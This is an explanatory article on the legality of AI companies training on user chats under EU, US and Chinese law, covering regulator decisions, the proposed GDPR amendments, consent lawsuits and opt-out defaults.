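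On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision without considering that question. OpenAI had appealed on ten grounds, and the judge decided the case on the first, that the Garante was the wrong authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, after the Italian proceedings began but nearly nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court held that the Garante should have sent the entire file to Ireland, as other national regulators had done.

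Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Europe has issued one fine over generative AI, which has since been annulled. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the original questions, including the legal ground for training. For now, the annulled fine gives neither side a precedent on whether OpenAI's use of chats was lawful.

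### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may settle part of this by changing the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would explicitly name legitimate interests as a possible ground for developing and running AI. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor saw no need for the clause and wanted a clearer right to object if lawmakers kept it.

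Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described a compromise text of 15 April 2026 in which the member states opposed the clause. On 21 October, they agreed a position that includes it, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. That position isn't law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council.

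KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German guide to the text, explains that the new Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interests without asking for consent, but would keep the balancing test. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, argues that the clause would make nearly any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including training on chats from years ago. KIberblick's reading follows the wording more closely, because the clause refers to the existing ground, which includes the balancing test. But noyb has a point about the effect, because a regulator would find it harder to tell a company that training does not justify using people's data if the law names training as an example of a legitimate interest.

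Users could also lose the unconditional right to object that the Commission originally proposed. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, warned that such a right would be difficult to apply in offices where chatbots become as common as e-mail, since a company could hardly keep one employee's data out of them. The governments' text refers instead to the existing Article 21. If that remains, a provider could in principle replace an opt-out switch that requires no explanation with a form asking for reasons, although this would weaken its case when its interests are weighed against those of users.

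The text would create a new exception for sensitive data. Companies could have such data in a training set if it was there incidentally and they had not set out to collect it. They would have to delete what they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This exception suits web pages better than chats, because a company that trains on conversations in which many people discuss their health should expect to find health data there. It is debatable whether such data is incidental.

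Another clause concerns pseudonymised data, which a company has stripped of direct identifiers but someone can still link back to individuals. It would no longer count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. Firms that process data on a provider's behalf would stay under the GDPR even if they could not identify anyone. That should include contractors who read chats for OpenAI, as in Project Lily.

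*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. noyb lists Germany among the supporters, but Rudl's account is more convincing because it gives the German government's reasons. Germany wanted a study of the package's effects and different rules on cookies. These reasons had little to do with training on chats.

### The United States: keeping promises

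The United States has no general federal privacy law. It has laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records held by doctors and insurers, but these do not usually cover what someone tells a chatbot. For most consumer chats, the main federal rule is the ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces.

Under that rule, a company that trains on chats by default and says so openly probably hasn't deceived anyone. The legal risk comes from changing the terms later. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to permit training on data they had already collected could be unfair or deceptive. It cited two of its earlier cases, both of which ended in settlements. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, of promising not to share customers' details,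 then changing its policy and renting out details it already had. In 2023 it accused the genetic testing company 1Health of widening the list of businesses that could receive customers' data and not properly telling existing customers.

Such settlements usually require a company to get clear agreement before it applies new terms to old data. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up met part of that standard. It was weakest for old chats that users resumed, because they had written the earlier messages under the previous opt-in promise. Someone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the pre-set switch had not clearly agreed to let the company train on those messages.

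The FTC is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI violated consumer protection law, and in October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about privacy policies as well as safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Training defaults could come up because the FTC asked about privacy policies, but the public reports don't establish that they are a target.

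State laws fill some of the gap. Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia require consent before a company processes sensitive data such as a health diagnosis, while California gives people the right to limit some uses of it. But these laws have exceptions. Virginia's, for example, does not restrict internal research to improve a company's products, and a provider could argue that training counts as such research.

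### Lawsuits over consent

American users have also sued, and a central question is whether clicking through the terms at sign-up counts as consent. In *Couture v. OpenAI*, a Californian alleges that the company wrongly disclosed ChatGPT queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal judge in southern California in July to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company's argument that all the claims fail "because she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy". The judge had not ruled when that report appeared in August.

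The case concerns disclosure, but the same argument would cover training, which OpenAI's policy also describes. In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests, and a general acceptance of terms would be unlikely to count as consent.

A September 2026 ruling for Meta suggests that the argument can succeed. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*, a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Meta's messaging services secretly captured users' voiceprints, finding that the plaintiff had agreed to the use of personal data when opening an account. The decision depends on Meta's terms and does not bind judges in the OpenAI cases.

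Users may also struggle to show what happened to their data. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* covers a suit that accused Google of tracking people's private e-mails, chats and video calls through Gemini. The judge dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not specified what data Google accessed or what future harm they might suffer, but allowed them to try again. A person who suspects that a provider trained on a particular chat faces the same difficulty, since only the provider can check whether it did.

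In the proposed class action of September 2026 over contractors reading chats, the two plaintiffs instead accuse OpenAI of misleading them about how private their conversations are, Law360 reports. If they can prove that, their acceptance of the terms may not help OpenAI much, because people cannot knowingly agree to something a company has misdescribed. OpenAI's help page does disclose human access, so a court might have to decide whether users would reasonably have found and understood that disclosure. OpenAI may dispute the allegations.

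A case filed on 13 October 2026 concerns whether children can agree to the terms at all. A parent sued OpenAI in northern California on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI trained on sensitive data from millions of children without valid parental consent. According to the complaint, a child only has to enter a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue" to open an account.

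The plaintiffs rely on two California statutes. Under one, a child's claim to have a parent's consent does not count as consent. The other prevents minors from making contracts about personal property that is not in their immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs argue that chat data is such property and that ChatGPT's terms, including the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration, are therefore void for anyone under 18. If a court agreed, it would not matter whether the training switch was easy to find, because there would never have been a valid contract with the minor.

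They want the terms declared void and, more unusually, a share of OpenAI or its cash value, in proportion to the number of tokens each child contributed. The complaint compares this to a thief making wine from stolen grapes, and says the victim should get the value of the wine. Tokens would be simple to count but a poor measure of what each child added to the models, because a long chat can add nothing while one correction may end up in a preference pair. When Bot Mutiny published its summary the next day, no court had ruled on the claims and OpenAI had not filed a response.

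The younger child may have an additional argument under federal law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires services that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. Whether OpenAI knew a particular user's age would be a central issue.

### China: four clicks, or a separate yes

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, requires consent or another listed ground for processing personal data, and the list has no general equivalent of legitimate interests. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI apply the same requirement to training data. A Chinese provider therefore could not rely on legitimate interests, the usual argument of European providers.

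In practice, the authorities have accepted something close to an opt-out. In February 2024 TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published security requirements for providers seeking approval to offer a chatbot to the public. A provider that trains on what users type must give them a convenient way to turn this off, and the document suggests, as an example, a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. The provider must also tell users prominently that it collects their input and how to stop it. ChatGPT isn't officially available in China, but its training switch, under Settings and then Data controls, would probably meet the four-click suggestion. A notice on a help page would be less likely to count as prominent.

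The guidance does not explain how an opt-out setting fits with a law based on consent. Presumably, a provider obtains consent through its privacy policy when a user signs up, and the setting lets the user withdraw it.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a stricter rule for services that simulate human personality and offer emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Unless another law allowed it, these services could train on users' conversations or sensitive personal information only with "separate consent", which in Chinese law means agreement to one particular use, apart from the general terms. A setting that is on by default would not qualify. People tell companions things they might not tell a search engine, which is a good reason to treat these services differently, but many people confide in general assistants too. A user who asks a general assistant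 for advice about a divorce could end up with less protection than one who chats with a companion about the weather.

### Is a switch that starts on enough?

| Place and type of data | Enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if the provider relies on consent | No | The user has to take a clear action |
| EU, if it relies on legitimate interests | Possibly | It must pass the three-step test and respect objections |
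| EU, health and similar data | No | It needs explicit consent or another exception |
| US, most adults' chats | Usually | It must describe the training honestly and not quietly change the terms for old data |
| US, children under 13 | No, where the federal children's law applies | A parent has to give verifiable consent |
| China, ordinary chatbots | Apparently, under the 2024 guidance | Users need a prominent notice and an easy off switch |
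| China, human-like services | No, under the 2025 draft | Training needs separate consent |

In Ohio, the shop owner would have little to complain about over OpenAI's training on the first six months of chats if its terms described that training accurately. In Hamburg, the owner could complain to the local regulator, which would probably pass the case to Ireland, where OpenAI would have to justify its use of the chats. The customers on the list the owner pasted into ChatGPT would have a stronger complaint than the Hamburg owner, because they could never turn off the training setting, but they would first have to find out that their names were in the chat.
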